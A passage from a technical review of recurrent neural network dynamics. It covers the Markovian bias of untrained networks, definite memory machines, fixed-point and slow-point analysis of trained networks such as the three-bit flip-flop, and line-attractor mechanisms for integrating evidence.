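A researcher who clustered these states would find four distinct groups and could extract a four-state automaton with consistent transitions, whose state records the last two symbols. A finer clustering would find eight groups, one for each combination of the last three symbols. If 0.8 replaces 0.4, the maps are still contractions, but the ranges for strings ending in a and in b overlap, and the groups become less distinct. Networks with more units have more dimensions in which to separate the groups.

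Whether random weights give contractions depends on their size and on the type of unit. L is at most the steepest slope of the squashing function times the largest factor by which the weight matrix stretches any vector. The logistic function's slope never exceeds 1/4, so Kolen's matrices could break the assumption only by stretching some vector more than fourfold, and fewer than one in 300 such matrices do. The slope of tanh reaches 1, so a tanh network with the same weights is much more likely to break the assumption, and its untrained dynamics may not be contracting.

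### Definite memory machines

A definite memory machine is a device whose output depends only on the last m symbols, for some fixed m. Hammer and Tiňo, in *Recurrent Neural Networks with Small Weights Implement Definite Memory Machines* (2003), proved that these machines can approximate any recurrent network whose input maps are contractions on a bounded state space and whose output changes by at most a constant κ times the distance between two hidden states. For every tolerance ε > 0, there is a definite memory machine whose output stays within ε of the network's on every string, however long.

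Tiňo, Hammer and Bodén, in *Markovian bias of neural-based architectures with feedback connections*, give the proof for a finite alphabet:

1. Run the network on the whole string. Separately, restart it from its initial state and run it on the last m symbols only.
2. By the argument above, the two final states are at most LᵐD apart, so the outputs differ by at most κLᵐD.
3. Choose m large enough that κLᵐD is at most ε.
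4. There are only finitely many strings of up to m symbols, so a table can hold the network's output for each. That table is the definite memory machine.

In the other direction, a network with small weights can simulate any definite memory machine. The theorem holds for any L below 1, but the table in step 4 soon becomes enormous. With κ = 1, D = 2, ε = 0.01 and an alphabet of two symbols:

| L | Symbols of memory needed | Entries for strings of that length |
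|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 6 | 64 |
| 0.6 | 11 | 2,048 |
| 0.9 | 51 | about 2 × 10¹⁵ |
| 0.99 | 528 | about 10¹⁵⁹ |

Saying that a strongly contracting network remembers only its most recent symbols describes it completely, because those symbols are few. The same description is true of a network with a contraction coefficient of L = 0.99, but it has no practical use because the network's state can depend on hundreds of symbols.

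Hammer and Tiňo also saw a possible benefit for learning. With A symbols and a memory of m symbols, there are Aᵐ possible contexts, so a contracting network can represent only a limited class of functions. (The chapter by Tiňo, Hammer and Bodén mistakenly gives mᴬ.) This limit allows a guarantee that performance on enough random examples carries over to new ones, whatever the distribution of the strings. For unrestricted recurrent networks, the known guarantees depend on that distribution, because the networks' complexity can grow without limit as strings get longer.

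### Predicting with an untrained network

If an untrained network already sorts histories by their recent symbols, its hidden states should be useful for prediction. In 2004 Tiňo, Čerňanský and Beňušková, in *Markovian Architectural Bias of Recurrent Neural Networks*, measured how useful. They turned a network into what they called a neural prediction machine:

1. Run the network on the training sequence with its weights fixed, and record every hidden state.
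2. Group the recorded states into M clusters with the K-means algorithm, which places M centres and assigns each state to the nearest.
3. Run the sequence again and count, for each cluster, how often each symbol came next.
4. To predict, let the network update its hidden state as usual, find the nearest centre, and use that cluster's frequencies as probabilities.

The procedure discards only the network's output layer. Grid extraction replaces each hidden state with the representative of its cell, but here the network's own dynamics update the state. Tiňo and colleagues saw this as an answer to Kolen's complaint that extraction throws the network away. But the procedure doesn't produce a compact automaton to inspect.

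The natural comparison is with a Markov model, which predicts the next symbol from the last few. With four symbols, a model that looks back four steps has 256 contexts, and one that looks back five has 1,024, so a fixed-order model soon has too little data for each context. A variable-length Markov model extends a context by another symbol only where this changes the predicted probabilities enough. The prediction machine also varies its memory length, because K-means places more centres where hidden states are dense, and dense regions hold many histories with a long common ending. But it lengthens the memory without checking whether the extra symbols improve the prediction.

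The networks were simple recurrent networks with 16 logistic hidden units and initial weights between −0.5 and 0.5. Such a random matrix stretches vectors by at most about 2.3, so L is typically below 0.6. Networks with four or eight units did not consistently match the variable-length Markov models, and networks with 32 units did not do significantly better than those with 16. Tiňo and colleagues averaged their results over ten runs. They report the results from training with an extended Kalman filter, which adjusts each weight's learning rate separately and did slightly better than real-time recurrent learning.

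They used two data sets. For the first, they took 10,000 changes in the intensity of a chaotic laser, converted them into four symbols for large and small rises and falls, and kept the last 2,000 for testing. Long stretches of this sequence can be predicted from a few recent symbols, but occasional events require a longer memory. The second data set came from a context-free language in which each 1 is matched by a later 3 and each 2 by a later 4, in mirror order, as in 122443. They joined 1,000 random strings of 2 to 20 symbols to make the training sequence and another 1,000 to make the test sequence. Predicting the last symbol of a 20-symbol string requires information about the first.

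The score is the average of −log₄ p, where p is the probability the model gave the symbol that came next. A perfect predictor scores 0, and giving all four symbols equal probability scores 1.

| Model | Laser | Context-free language |
|---|---|---|
| Best variable-length Markov model, up to 300 contexts | 0.20 | 0.62 |
| Prediction machine from the untrained network | 0.17 | 0.68 |
| Trained network, using its own outputs | 0.14 | 0.52 |
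| Prediction machine from the trained network | 0.14 | 0.51 |
| Estimated best possible score | – | 0.477 |

On the laser data, the untrained network beat the best Markov model. Training improved the score from 0.17 to 0.14, raising the typical probability of the correct symbol from 79% to 82%. The researchers had chosen the training settings that gave the best results, so careless training does not explain the small gain. On the context-free language, the untrained network did slightly worse than the Markov model, and training closed almost four fifths of the gap between its score and the best possible one.

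The trained networks also needed fewer clusters. On the context-free language, prediction machines built from trained networks reached 0.51 with anywhere from 20 to 140 clusters, while those built from untrained networks improved a great deal as the number grew. An untrained network separates histories by their last symbols, whether or not the difference affects what comes next. It seems that training moved states with the same future closer together, so a few clusters were enough.

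Random weights are not even necessary for this kind of prediction. The chapter by Tiňo, Hammer and Bodén describes a machine in which each of four symbols has a corner of a square. Reading a symbol moves the state r a fixed fraction of the way towards the corner x of that symbol:

r → ρr + (1 − ρ)x

In a large comparison, prediction machines built on this rule did almost as well as variable-length Markov models of similar size, and both did better than fixed-order Markov models. The rule has no weights to learn, and it resembles an untrained network only in that its maps are contractions.

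### Parity and counting are out of reach

The bias cannot help with tasks that need information from arbitrarily far back, such as parity. If two strings start with 0 and 1 and then share the same k symbols, they have opposite parity for every k. In a contracting network, however, their hidden states end at most LᵏD apart. When k is large, an output that varies smoothly with the hidden state is therefore almost the same for both.

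The one-unit parity network with gain 0.9 does not contradict the theorem, even though its maps are contractions and the sign of its state is always right in exact arithmetic. The theorem requires a limit on how fast the output changes with the hidden state, and a hard threshold has no such limit because it jumps from "reject" to "accept" at a single point.

Counting fails for the same reason. The string aⁿbⁿ belongs to the language and aⁿ⁺¹bⁿ does not, but they share their last 2n symbols. At n = 5, L = 0.4 and D = 2, their hidden states are at most about 0.0002 apart. The trained counters solved this with a saddle point, where the map for b enlarges the stored difference at every step. A contraction cannot have a saddle point.

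The remaining languages are those in which the last m symbols decide whether a string belongs, the same ones that networks can still recognize under Gaussian noise. None of Tomita's seven languages is of this kind, so if a network starts with small weights and learns to classify one of them correctly on strings of every length, at least one of its maps must have stopped being a contraction during training.

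The initial contraction may still make parity easier to learn, because in van Rossem and Saxe's model it helps hidden states merge into the states of an automaton.

### The untrained network as a baseline

Tiňo and colleagues concluded that researchers should compare a trained network with two baselines, a variable-length Markov model and a prediction machine built from the same network before training. The second takes very little work to build, since it needs only one set of random weights and a clustering program. They criticized earlier comparisons, including Christiansen and Chater's, for using fixed-order Markov models, which are easier to beat.

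Clusters of hidden states therefore count as learned only where they differ from those of the untrained network. Grouping by recent symbols is not enough, because untrained networks do this too. It is better evidence of learning if the network groups histories that have different endings but the same future, or separates histories that have the same ending but different futures. In a network trained on parity, for example, two strings that share their last ten symbols but differ in parity should produce hidden states that are far apart.

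The same caution applies to fractals. Tiňo and Hammer, in *Architectural Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2003), showed that the hidden states of networks with small weights form fractal clusters, and gave upper and lower bounds on the clusters' dimension. If the maps for all A symbols contract by the same factor L, the dimension is at most log A / log(1/L). For two symbols and L = 0.61 this bound is 1.4, the value Pollack estimated for his network trained on Tomita's seventh set. The formula does not explain Pollack's figure, because the maps in trained networks of this kind are generally not contractions, but it does mean a dimension of 1.4 need not result from training.

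An untrained LSTM would also be a stricter baseline for recent work on belief states. The 2025 comparison of transformers and LSTMs ruled out a memory of only three symbols as an explanation for its results, but an untrained LSTM's activations may hold a trace of many more.

### Echo state networks

Jaeger's echo state network keeps its random recurrent weights fixed and trains only the output weights, usually by linear regression. This avoids both backpropagation through time and the bifurcations that make recurrent training unstable. The method requires the hidden state to depend only on the input history, not on the initial state, and a contracting state update guarantees this. Maass proposed a related design, the liquid state machine, which runs in continuous time and usually consists of simulated spiking neurons.

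The theorem on definite memory machines also covers echo state networks, provided the output does not feed back into the hidden state. Tiňo, Hammer and Bodén argue that random weights do not limit which definite memory machines a network can implement. With a nonlinear function such as tanh, different strings of length m almost surely lead to different hidden states, so a flexible enough output layer can give each string any desired answer. A linear output layer can do the same if there is about one hidden unit for every such string. For example, a network that reads a binary sequence needs about 1,024 units to give any desired answer for the last ten symbols, such as their parity. Each further symbol of memory would double the number of units.

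## Finding fixed points in large trained networks, 2013–2021

A contracting echo state network retains information only about recent symbols unless its output feeds back into the hidden state. Sussillo and Barak (2013), in *Opening the Black Box*, used such feedback to train a network of 1,000 units to hold three bits in memory. They then looked for the network's fixed points to find out how it stored the bits.

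Earlier analyses of fixed points, including the linearization of two-unit counters, dealt with networks of two or three units, whose state spaces were small enough to draw. Researchers cannot draw a 1,000-dimensional space or search it with a grid, which would need 10¹⁰⁰⁰ points at ten per axis. Running a network forward in time leads to its stable fixed points, and running it backward leads to points that repel in every direction. Neither leads to a saddle point, because the state moves away along the repelling directions when time runs forward and along the attracting directions when it runs backward. Yet much of the computation in trained networks depends on saddle points, as it did in the counters.

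### Minimizing the speed of the state

Sussillo and Barak's networks run in continuous time. Unit i of the hidden state x follows

dxᵢ/dt = −xᵢ + Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ tanh(xⱼ) + Σₖ Bᵢₖ uₖ

where u is the input and W and B are weight matrices. With the input held constant, the right-hand side depends only on x. Call it F(x). It is the velocity of the hidden state, and a fixed point is a state where F(x) = 0. Sussillo and Barak turned the search for such states into a minimization problem by defining

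q(x) = ½ |F(x)|²

This is half the squared speed, the formula for the kinetic energy of an object with a mass of 1. It is zero at fixed points and positive everywhere else. For a network that updates in steps, the change in one step, f(h) − h, takes the place of F. *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019) gives this version. The whole method has six steps:

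1. Choose a constant input. If the real input consists of short pulses, choose zero.
2. Run the trained network on its task, record the hidden states, and pick some of them at random as starting points.
3. From each starting point, adjust x to make q smaller until the optimizer stops.
4. If q is zero to within numerical tolerance, record a fixed point. If the optimizer has stopped at a minimum above zero, record a slow point. To collect more slow points, stop each run as soon as q falls below a chosen cutoff.
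5. Linearize at every recorded point. The matrix of first derivatives J has entries Wᵢⱼ(1 − tanh²(xⱼ)), minus 1 on the diagonal.
6. Compute the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of J. A displacement along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ changes as e^(λt), so it shrinks if the real part of λ is negative and grows if it is positive. An imaginary part gives the speed of rotation in radians per unit of time.

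An input map acts in steps, so the border between shrinking and growing is an eigenvalue with an absolute value of 1. This is consistent with the convention for continuous networks, because simulating one in steps of length Δt turns an eigenvalue λ into 1 + Δt·λ.

The search finds saddle points because it does not follow the network's own motion. Near a fixed point p, F(p + e) is about Je, so q is about ½|Je|². Unless J has a zero eigenvalue, this is positive in every direction, whether the state moves towards p in that direction or away from it. Every such fixed point is therefore the bottom of a bowl in q. Sussillo and Barak illustrate this with the system

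dx/dt = (1 − x²)y  dy/dt = x/2 − y

The system has stable fixed points at (1, ½) and (−1, −½) and a saddle point at (0, 0), where the eigenvalues are about 0.37 and −1.37. A state released at (0.1, 0.05) moves to (1, ½), but gradient descent on q from the same point leads to the saddle point.

Recorded states provide the many starting points that the search needs because q can have many minima. Starting from them also favors fixed points near the states the network visits, which are the ones most likely to matter for its task.

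### Why linearization works at slow points

For small displacements e from any point x*, fixed or not,

F(x* + e) = F(x*) + Je + second-order terms

A linear description is useful where Je is the largest of the three terms. Suppose J multiplies the length of e by m, and the second-order terms are at most c|e|². Then Je is the largest if

|F(x*)| / m < |e| < m / c

At a fixed point the lower limit on displacement is zero, so linearization works for all displacements up to some size. It also works near a slow point, but only in a ring around it, which exists as long as the speed |F(x*)| is below m²/c.

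This argument fails in any direction in which m is close to zero. Slow points usually have one, because q can have a smooth minimum above zero only where J has a zero eigenvalue. Sussillo and Barak's example is

dx/dt = y − x² − ¼ − a  dy/dt = x − y

The system has two fixed points when a is negative. They meet at a = 0 and disappear when a is positive, in a saddle-node bifurcation. At a = 0.3 no fixed point is left, but q still has a minimum at (0.5, 0.65), which the paper calls the "ghost" of a fixed point. The eigenvalues there are 0 along the diagonal (1, 1) and −2 across it. (The paper prints −√2, but its matrix gives −2.) The state therefore moves quickly to the diagonal and then drifts along it, driven by the constant term F(x*). The single unit x → tanh(2x + 0.54), which needs about forty steps to change sign, passes the same kind of slow point near x = −0.71, where it moves by only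 about 0.004 per step.

Whether the drift matters depends on how long the task lasts. A cutoff of q = 10⁻¹⁰ corresponds to a speed of 0.000014, which adds up to 0.0003 over 20 units of time. With a cutoff of 10⁻⁴, the speed is 0.014 and the drift could reach 0.28 over the same time. In a task of that length, a point that meets the first cutoff is effectively fixed, but one that meets only the second may not be.

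### A sine-wave generator and a moving average

Sussillo and Barak tested the method on three tasks. For the first two described here, they trained all the weights by gradient-based optimization.

A network of 200 units was trained to produce a sine wave at one of 51 frequencies between 0.1 and 0.6 radians per second, with a constant input specifying which. For each frequency, its hidden state moved around a closed loop that stayed far from any fixed point. With the matching constant input included in F, the search found a fixed point in the middle of each loop. Each fixed point had two unstable directions, with a pair of complex eigenvalues whose imaginary part closely matched the target frequency. The linear term was at least twice as large as the second-order term along all the loops, which explains why the linear approximation predicts the frequency so far from the fixed point. It doesn't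 explain the size of the loops, because a linear spiral with a positive growth rate would widen for ever.

The other network had 100 units. It received pulses with values between −1 and 1, separated by 5 to 30 seconds, and had to output the average of the last two. A designer might give such a network a plane of stable fixed points, with one dimension for each remembered value. The trained network had something close to this, a two-dimensional sheet of slow points. At each of them, two eigenvalues were close to zero and the other 98 corresponded to quickly decaying directions. The search found only two points on the sheet that counted as fixed, and Sussillo and Barak note that even these may be slow points, since q there was about 10⁻²¹ and not exactly zero. When they ran the network for 1,000 seconds without input, the state drifted slowly along the sheet towards or away from these two points.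 A normal trial lasted about 30 seconds, too short for the drift to cause much error.

They then tried to replace the network with linear systems between pulses. They simulated each pulse with the full network, then moved the state forward using the linearization at the nearest of 2,000 slow points. The mean squared error was 0.0067 for the newest value and 0.074 for the previous one, which correspond to typical errors of about 0.08 and 0.27 on values that range from −1 to 1. The linear systems therefore closely reproduced how the network stores a new value, but only roughly how it shifts the old one.

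Sussillo and Barak also added random noise to the recurrent weights. When the noise had a standard deviation of 0.006, the outputs drifted and q rose at all the slow points, but the sheet stayed in roughly the same place and the mean squared error of the output remained below 0.01 on average. A search for only true fixed points would have missed the mechanism in the network with or without the noise.

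### The three-bit flip-flop

The 1,000-unit network performs a task that an automaton can also perform, so the dynamical and automaton descriptions can be compared directly. The network has three input channels and three outputs. Each input channel is usually silent but occasionally carries a short pulse of +1 or −1. Each output must show the sign of the last pulse on its own channel and ignore the other channels.

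If two pulses never coincide, the automaton has six input symbols: 1+, 1−, 2+, 2−, 3+ and 3−. Its eight states are the possible combinations of remembered signs:

| State | 1+ | 1− | 2+ | 2− | 3+ | 3− |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −−− | +−− | −−− | −+− | −−− | −−+ | −−− |
| +−− | +−− | −−− | ++− | +−− | +−+ | +−− |
| −+− | ++− | −+− | −+− | −−− | −++ | −+− |
| −−+ | +−+ | −−+ | −++ | −−+ | −−+ | −−− |
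| ++− | ++− | −+− | ++− | +−− | +++ | ++− |
| +−+ | +−+ | −−+ | +++ | +−+ | +−+ | +−− |
| −++ | +++ | −++ | −++ | −−+ | −++ | −+− |
| +++ | +++ | −++ | +++ | +−+ | +++ | ++− |

This automaton outputs the three signs of its current state instead of accepting or rejecting. Half of its 48 transitions change one sign, and the other half leave the state unchanged.

Sussillo and Barak kept the network's random recurrent weights and trained only the output weights, which affect the hidden state through feedback. They set the input to zero, started 600 searches from states recorded during all the transitions, and found 26 distinct fixed points. Eight were stable, one for each memory. Of the other 18, 16 were saddle points with a single unstable direction and two had four unstable directions.

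To see what a saddle point does, they concentrated on the transition from −−− to +−−. They varied the strength of the pulse from 0 to 1 and let the network settle after each one. As the pulse got stronger, the state came closer and closer to a saddle point before returning to −−−, until a strong enough pulse carried it past and it settled at +−−. The states that converge exactly to such a saddle point form a surface with 999 dimensions, which divides the 1,000-dimensional space locally into two basins. The automaton and the network therefore correspond as follows:

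| Automaton | Network |
|---|---|
| a state | a stable fixed point and its basin |
| staying in a state while no pulse arrives | attraction to the fixed point |
| a transition that changes a sign | a pulse pushes the hidden state across the boundary between two basins, on which a saddle point lies |
| a transition that changes nothing | a pulse moves the hidden state, but not out of its basin, and the state returns |
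| the output in a state | weighted sums of the unit activities at the fixed point |

The automaton does not represent size or time. It has no entry for a pulse of half the normal strength, and no measure of how much noise a memory can survive. It changes state at once, while the hidden state takes time to settle, and a second pulse that arrives before then would act on a state that is not in the table. The automaton also has no counterpart to the surplus fixed points. Only 12 pairs of memories differ in one sign, and some pairs have more than one saddle point between them. The two fixed points with four unstable directions appeared to connect three memories each and had no obvious use.

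Sussillo and Barak learned the transition table by running the network with pulses. Their searches for fixed points held the input at zero, so the 26 points show which memories are neighbours but not which pulse moves the network from one to another.

*Interpreting recurrent neural networks behaviour via excitable network attractors* (2018) describes a recurrent network as a directed graph whose nodes are attractors and whose edges are trajectories that lead from one attractor to another after a small push. The test case is a two-bit flip-flop with 20 possible actions, which matches four states times five inputs (four kinds of pulse, and silence). The graph has the same form as an automaton, but each node and edge stands for an identifiable object in the state space.

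Networks can also implement the same automaton with different dynamics. In *Different eigenvalue distributions encode the same temporal tasks in recurrent neural networks* (2020), networks trained on a simpler flip-flop task behaved very differently from one another, and a network could hold a memory either at a fixed point or in an oscillation. This agrees with Casey's theorem, which requires an attractor for every loop of the automaton but not a particular kind of attractor. In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, Maheswaranathan and Williams found more agreement between networks. The geometry of the hidden states varied greatly between architectures, but the arrangement of fixed points and the transitions between them often appeared to be the same.

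### Fixed points that the search misses

Early programs for this kind of analysis used derivatives worked out by hand for one type of network. *FixedPointFinder* (Golub and Sussillo, 2018) is a toolbox that computes the derivatives automatically and works with any recurrent architecture, including LSTMs. Its example, a 16-unit LSTM trained on the three-bit flip-flop, has eight stable fixed points with saddle points between them, like the 1,000-unit network.

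Neither the toolbox nor the original method guarantees that the search finds every fixed point. Each search ends in one minimum of q, and a fixed point far from all the starting points may never turn up. Katz and Reggia (2016), in *Identifying Fixed Points in Recurrent Neural Networks using Directional Fibers*, wrote that they knew of no method that efficiently and precisely locates all the fixed points of an arbitrary network. They proposed to follow a curve that contains all of them:

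1. For a network that updates in steps, let f(v) = tanh(Wv) − v be the change in state v.
2. Choose a direction c. The directional fiber of c consists of all states v at which the change points along c or directly against it, so that f(v) = αc for some number α.
3. With N units this gives N equations in N + 1 unknowns (the N entries of v, and α), so the solutions generally form a curve.
4. Every fixed point lies on the curve, at α = 0.
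5. Start somewhere on the curve, take a small step along its tangent, correct the result with Newton's method, and repeat. Record a fixed point whenever α passes through zero.

Katz and Reggia derived a step length that guarantees that the walk does not jump to another part of the curve. The walk can still miss fixed points, because the curve can consist of several separate pieces and the walk follows only one.

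The walk generally found significantly more fixed points than an existing solver on networks with 24 to 64 units. On one network with 64 units, it found 694 that the solver missed, but missed 476 that the solver found. Like the minimization of q, the solver could also stop at slow points. The counts depend on a tolerance, because rounding errors make computed copies of the same fixed point differ slightly. Katz and Reggia treated two points as one if no unit differed by more than about 5 × 10⁻⁷.

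The search found 26 fixed points in the flip-flop network, and there may be others. A missed fixed point far from the states the network visits would not change the explanation of how it stores three bits. But a search that starts from recorded states is not enough to show that a network has no other fixed points.

Networks of rectified linear units allow exact answers. Within a region where each unit's sign is known, the update is linear, and a fixed point of z → Az + W max(0, z) + h is

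z* = (I − A − WD)⁻¹ h

where D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each positive unit and a 0 for each of the others. If the signs of z* match D, the fixed point is real. If not, it is "virtual", because it lies outside the region for which the formula holds. Checking every region is possible for ten units, which give 1,024 regions, but 100 units give about 10³⁰. Eisenmann and colleagues therefore used a heuristic search called SCYFI, which also finds cycles. When it arrives at a virtual fixed point, it continues from the region where that point lies, and under some conditions the time it needs grows only linearly.

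Restricting the weights can make a complete search feasible. *Inferring stochastic low-rank recurrent neural networks from neural data* (2024) studies networks whose recurrent weight matrix has low rank. The hidden state in these networks can reach only some of the regions, which limits the number of equations to solve. The complete search found 17 fixed points in one such network, while an approximate search with the same number of matrix inversions generally missed some of them. The complete search may still require too much computation for networks of moderate rank. *Continuous-Time Piecewise-Linear Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) adapts SCYFI to continuous time and computes the exact position of limit cycles.

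### Inputs that keep changing

A fixed point exists only for a particular constant input. Sussillo and Barak's examples easily met this condition because the flip-flop network receives no input most of the time and the sine-wave generator's input stays constant within each trial. Sussillo and Barak named inputs that vary during the analysis as a possible extension.

Many tasks in neuroscience consist of periods with a constant input, such as a stimulus followed by a pause. *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs* treated the network in each period as a separate system with its own fixed points, and compared these between periods. *Computational mechanisms for temporal integration in the anterior claustrum* took the same approach with FixedPointFinder, running it separately on four periods of a trial, each time starting from all the states in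 the period and from 512 states drawn at random from the whole run.

A network that reads a string receives one symbol at each step. Studying one input map at a time, as Tino and colleagues did, works well if the same symbol often appears several times in a row in real strings. If such repeats are rare, the hidden state may never get near the fixed points of any single map.

Fixed points can still be informative if the network contracts strongly. *Riding the Fixed-Point Curve* (2026) examines the Continuous Thought Machine, a recurrent network that classifies images over a series of internal steps. The input to its state update changes at every step, and so does the fixed point. The largest eigenvalue at these fixed points had a median absolute value of only 0.15, and the distance to the fixed point typically shrank to about a tenth in one step. The state therefore almost reaches each fixed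 point before the next input moves it, so the trajectory follows the fixed points one step behind. If the eigenvalue were 0.9, each step would cover only a tenth of the distance, and the state would lag much further behind.

### Between the fixed points

Linearization describes a small neighbourhood of a fixed point, but a trajectory usually crosses the space between several. The theoretical support for linearization is the Hartman–Grobman theorem, which guarantees that a nonlinear system behaves qualitatively like its linearization in some region around a fixed point, provided that no eigenvalue is on the border between shrinking and growing. The theorem does not give the size of the region, and it does not cover a sheet of slow points, where two eigenvalues are close to zero by design. Smith, Linderman and Sussillo (2021), in *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian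 switching linear dynamical systems*, acknowledge that the theorem does not cover slow points but add that this has not seemed to cause major problems in practice.

Researchers were more concerned with two practical difficulties. The method returns a list of fixed points but does not match each hidden state to one of them, so researchers usually choose the nearest. And when a linearized system runs for many steps, its errors accumulate until it diverges from the network. Researchers therefore restarted it from the network's true state at every step, which is a much easier test because the system only has to predict one step ahead.

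Their solution was to train the network together with its own linear approximation. The approximation has a state a, which follows

aₜ = e + J(e)(aₜ₋₁ − e) + K(e)(uₜ − u*)

Here J(e) and K(e) are the network's derivatives with respect to the hidden state and the input, taken at an expansion point e and a reference input u*. A second, small network picks e on the basis of aₜ₋₁, so every state has a definite point to expand around. The training loss has four parts:

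1. the error of the recurrent network on the task;
2. the error of the approximation on the same task;
3. the squared distance between e and the state to which the recurrent network would move it, which makes e a fixed or slow point;
4. the squared distance between the hidden states of the two systems.

Smith and colleagues tested this on the three-bit flip-flop, training ten networks with the new method and ten with the ordinary one. Each network had 100 gated recurrent units, which are simpler relatives of the LSTM. The new approximation ran through whole trials without restarts, yet its error was much smaller than that of the standard linearization, which they restarted at every step.

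However, the joint training also changed the network's fixed points. The jointly trained network had eight fixed points for the eight memories, but all of them were only marginally stable, typically with two or three eigenvalues within 0.025 of 1. An error in a direction with eigenvalue 0.975 takes about 27 steps to halve, whereas in the one-unit parity network with gain 2 an error shrinks to a sixth in a single step. Ordinary training had led to a different set of fixed points, and when Smith and colleagues started the joint training from the weights of an ordinary trained network, its fixed points changed to the new arrangement as well. This change can't be detected from the eight-state automaton that describes the task, because the automaton is the same before and after.

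On a task that required adding up one of two noisy inputs, however, and in a network fitted to recordings from 202 neurons in a monkey, joint training left the fixed points much the same as ordinary training did. Smith and colleagues suggest using their method to test the fixed-point approach, since the approximation should fail only if a network's dynamics cannot be described by switching between linear systems. If the approximation succeeds, it shows that some network can solve the task with such dynamics. To show that an ordinarily trained network does so, researchers must also compare its fixed points with those of the jointly trained one.

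Another way to go beyond the neighbourhood of a fixed point is to compute the boundaries between basins directly. *Detecting Invariant Manifolds in ReLU-Based RNNs* (2025) starts at a fixed point found by SCYFI and moves the state slightly along the point's eigenvectors. Running the network forwards from there traces the paths that lead away from the point, and running it backwards traces those that lead to it. The procedure then fits a linear piece to the traced states in each region. The paths that lead to a saddle point like those in the flip-flop network form the boundary between two memories. An explicit boundary would show how strong a pulse must be to change the memory, without a separate simulation for every strength.

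## Mechanisms found by fixed-point analysis, 2013–2026

Sussillo and Barak's flip-flop network stores each of the eight combinations of three bits at its own stable fixed point. Other tasks require a network to remember a quantity that can take any value in a range, such as a running total of evidence. Networks trained on such tasks often store this quantity on a line attractor, a curve of fixed or slow points. A push along the curve moves the hidden state to a neighbouring point, where it stays, and a push away from the curve dies out.

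### How long a line attractor remembers

At each point of a line attractor, the linearized map has one eigenvalue close to 1, for the direction along the line, and the others are well below 1. A displacement in a direction with eigenvalue λ shrinks to λⁿ of its size after n steps, so it halves every ln 2 / |ln λ| steps, or about 69 steps for λ = 0.99. Researchers usually give the time constant 1/|ln λ|, the number of steps after which about 37% of the displacement is left.

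| Eigenvalue | Time constant | Steps to halve | Left after 175 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9.5 | 6.6 | almost nothing |
| 0.99 | 99.5 | 69 | 17% |
| 0.999 | 999.5 | 693 | 84% |

An eigenvalue of exactly 1 would preserve a stored value forever, but it would also preserve errors. In the parity network with gain 2, an error shrinks to a sixth of its size at each step. A line attractor cannot correct errors this way, because an error along the line is indistinguishable from evidence. Independent random errors of typical size 0.01 at each step would add up to about 0.13 after 175 steps.

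### Choosing which signal to add up

Mante, Sussillo and colleagues (2013), in *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex*, compared a recurrent network with recordings from macaque monkeys that had learned to select one of two noisy signals, motion or colour, and add it up to make a choice. The network receives two noisy signals and two constant inputs that indicate which signal matters. It must report whether the relevant signal is positive or negative on average.

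The trained network added up the evidence along a line attractor. A "selection vector" was proposed to explain how it ignored the irrelevant signal. Neuroscience News described this vector as directing colour signals to the line attractor when the question was about colour.

A system with two variables can show how such a selection works. Let x be the position along the line and y the distance from it, and let each step apply

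x → x + cy  y → y/2

Every state with y = 0 is a fixed point, so these states form a line attractor. Suppose a pulse of motion adds ½ to both x and y, while a pulse of colour adds ½ to x and subtracts ½ from y. The context sets c to ½ for motion and −½ for colour. In the motion context, x then develops as follows from a start at 0:

| Steps after the pulse | x after a motion pulse | x after a colour pulse |
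|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.875 | 0.125 |
| many | 1 | 0 |

The motion and colour pulses enter the system with the same strength, but in the motion context only the motion pulse leaves a lasting trace. In the colour context, only the colour pulse does. The map leaves the sum x + 2cy unchanged, so this sum determines where on the line the state settles. Its weights (1, 2c) are the left eigenvector for the eigenvalue 1. The right eigenvector gives the direction in which the system stores an input, and the left eigenvector determines how much of the input it stores. A network can therefore select a signal by turning its left eigenvector, without blocking the other signal at the input.

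The same selection is possible if c stays fixed and the context instead changes the direction in which each pulse pushes the state. Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani (2024), in *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, fitted linear models to recordings from monkeys performing this kind of task. A model in which the context changed the recurrent dynamics fitted as well as one in which it slightly changed the inputs, so the recordings do not show which mechanism the cortex uses. Explaining the recordings may not require a line attractor. In *Recurrent dynamics of prefrontal cortex during context-dependent decision-making*, a network fitted to the behaviour and the recorded responses kept both the relevant and irrelevant signals and had a grid of fixed points.

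### Which connections do the work

Researchers can test which parts of an artificial network its mechanism needs by altering the network. In *Operative dimensions in unconstrained connectivity of recurrent neural networks*, Krause, Cook and colleagues (2022) trained 20 networks of 100 units on the context-dependent task. The networks' activity stayed within fewer than ten dimensions, but when the researchers rebuilt one network's weight matrix from its principal components, starting with the largest, they needed 88 of the 100 to recover the original performance. Their criterion for recovery was loose, allowing up to four times the original error.

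The error did not fall steadily as they added components. With 60 components the network handled two of the test conditions correctly, but with 61 it made the same choice in both. The extra component substantially changed the dynamics only in the region that the state crosses at the start of a trial, but this sent the state to the wrong end, and nothing later in the trial could bring it back.

They therefore ranked directions by their effect on the dynamics. At many states along the network's normal trajectories, they removed one direction from the weight matrix and measured how far the next state moved. Fifteen of the directions in which the recurrent connections push the state were enough to match the original performance. When they ranked directions at random states instead, the top fifteen worked much less well. A mechanism found this way holds for the part of the state space that the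 task uses.

Valente, Pillow and Ostojic (2022), in *Extracting computational mechanisms from neural data using low-rank RNNs*, fitted much simpler networks to the activity of trained ones. Each simple network had a weight matrix of rank 1, in which the weight from unit j to unit i is a product mᵢnⱼ divided by the number of units, so its recurrent connections could generate only one internal variable. The simple networks closely reproduced the trained networks' activity, and also made the right choices when given the original output weights. When they instead reduced the rank of the original weight matrices directly, they needed rank 4 or 5 for a comparable fit.

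In the simple network, two groups of units select the relevant evidence and the internal variable adds it up. The context input changes where each group operates on its tanh curve. A unit on the flat part of the curve barely responds to changes in its input, so each context raises the influence of one group and lowers that of the other. These groups were not apparent in the weights of the original network. Valente and colleagues silenced the same units in the original network and report that the effects on its choices in the two contexts confirmed the mechanism.

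The fitted weights are less informative. In a check on data simulated from a network of known rank 1, the recovered weights correlated with the true ones at only 0.57, although the correlation was 0.99 for the part of the weights that affects the dynamics.

### Adding up good and bad words

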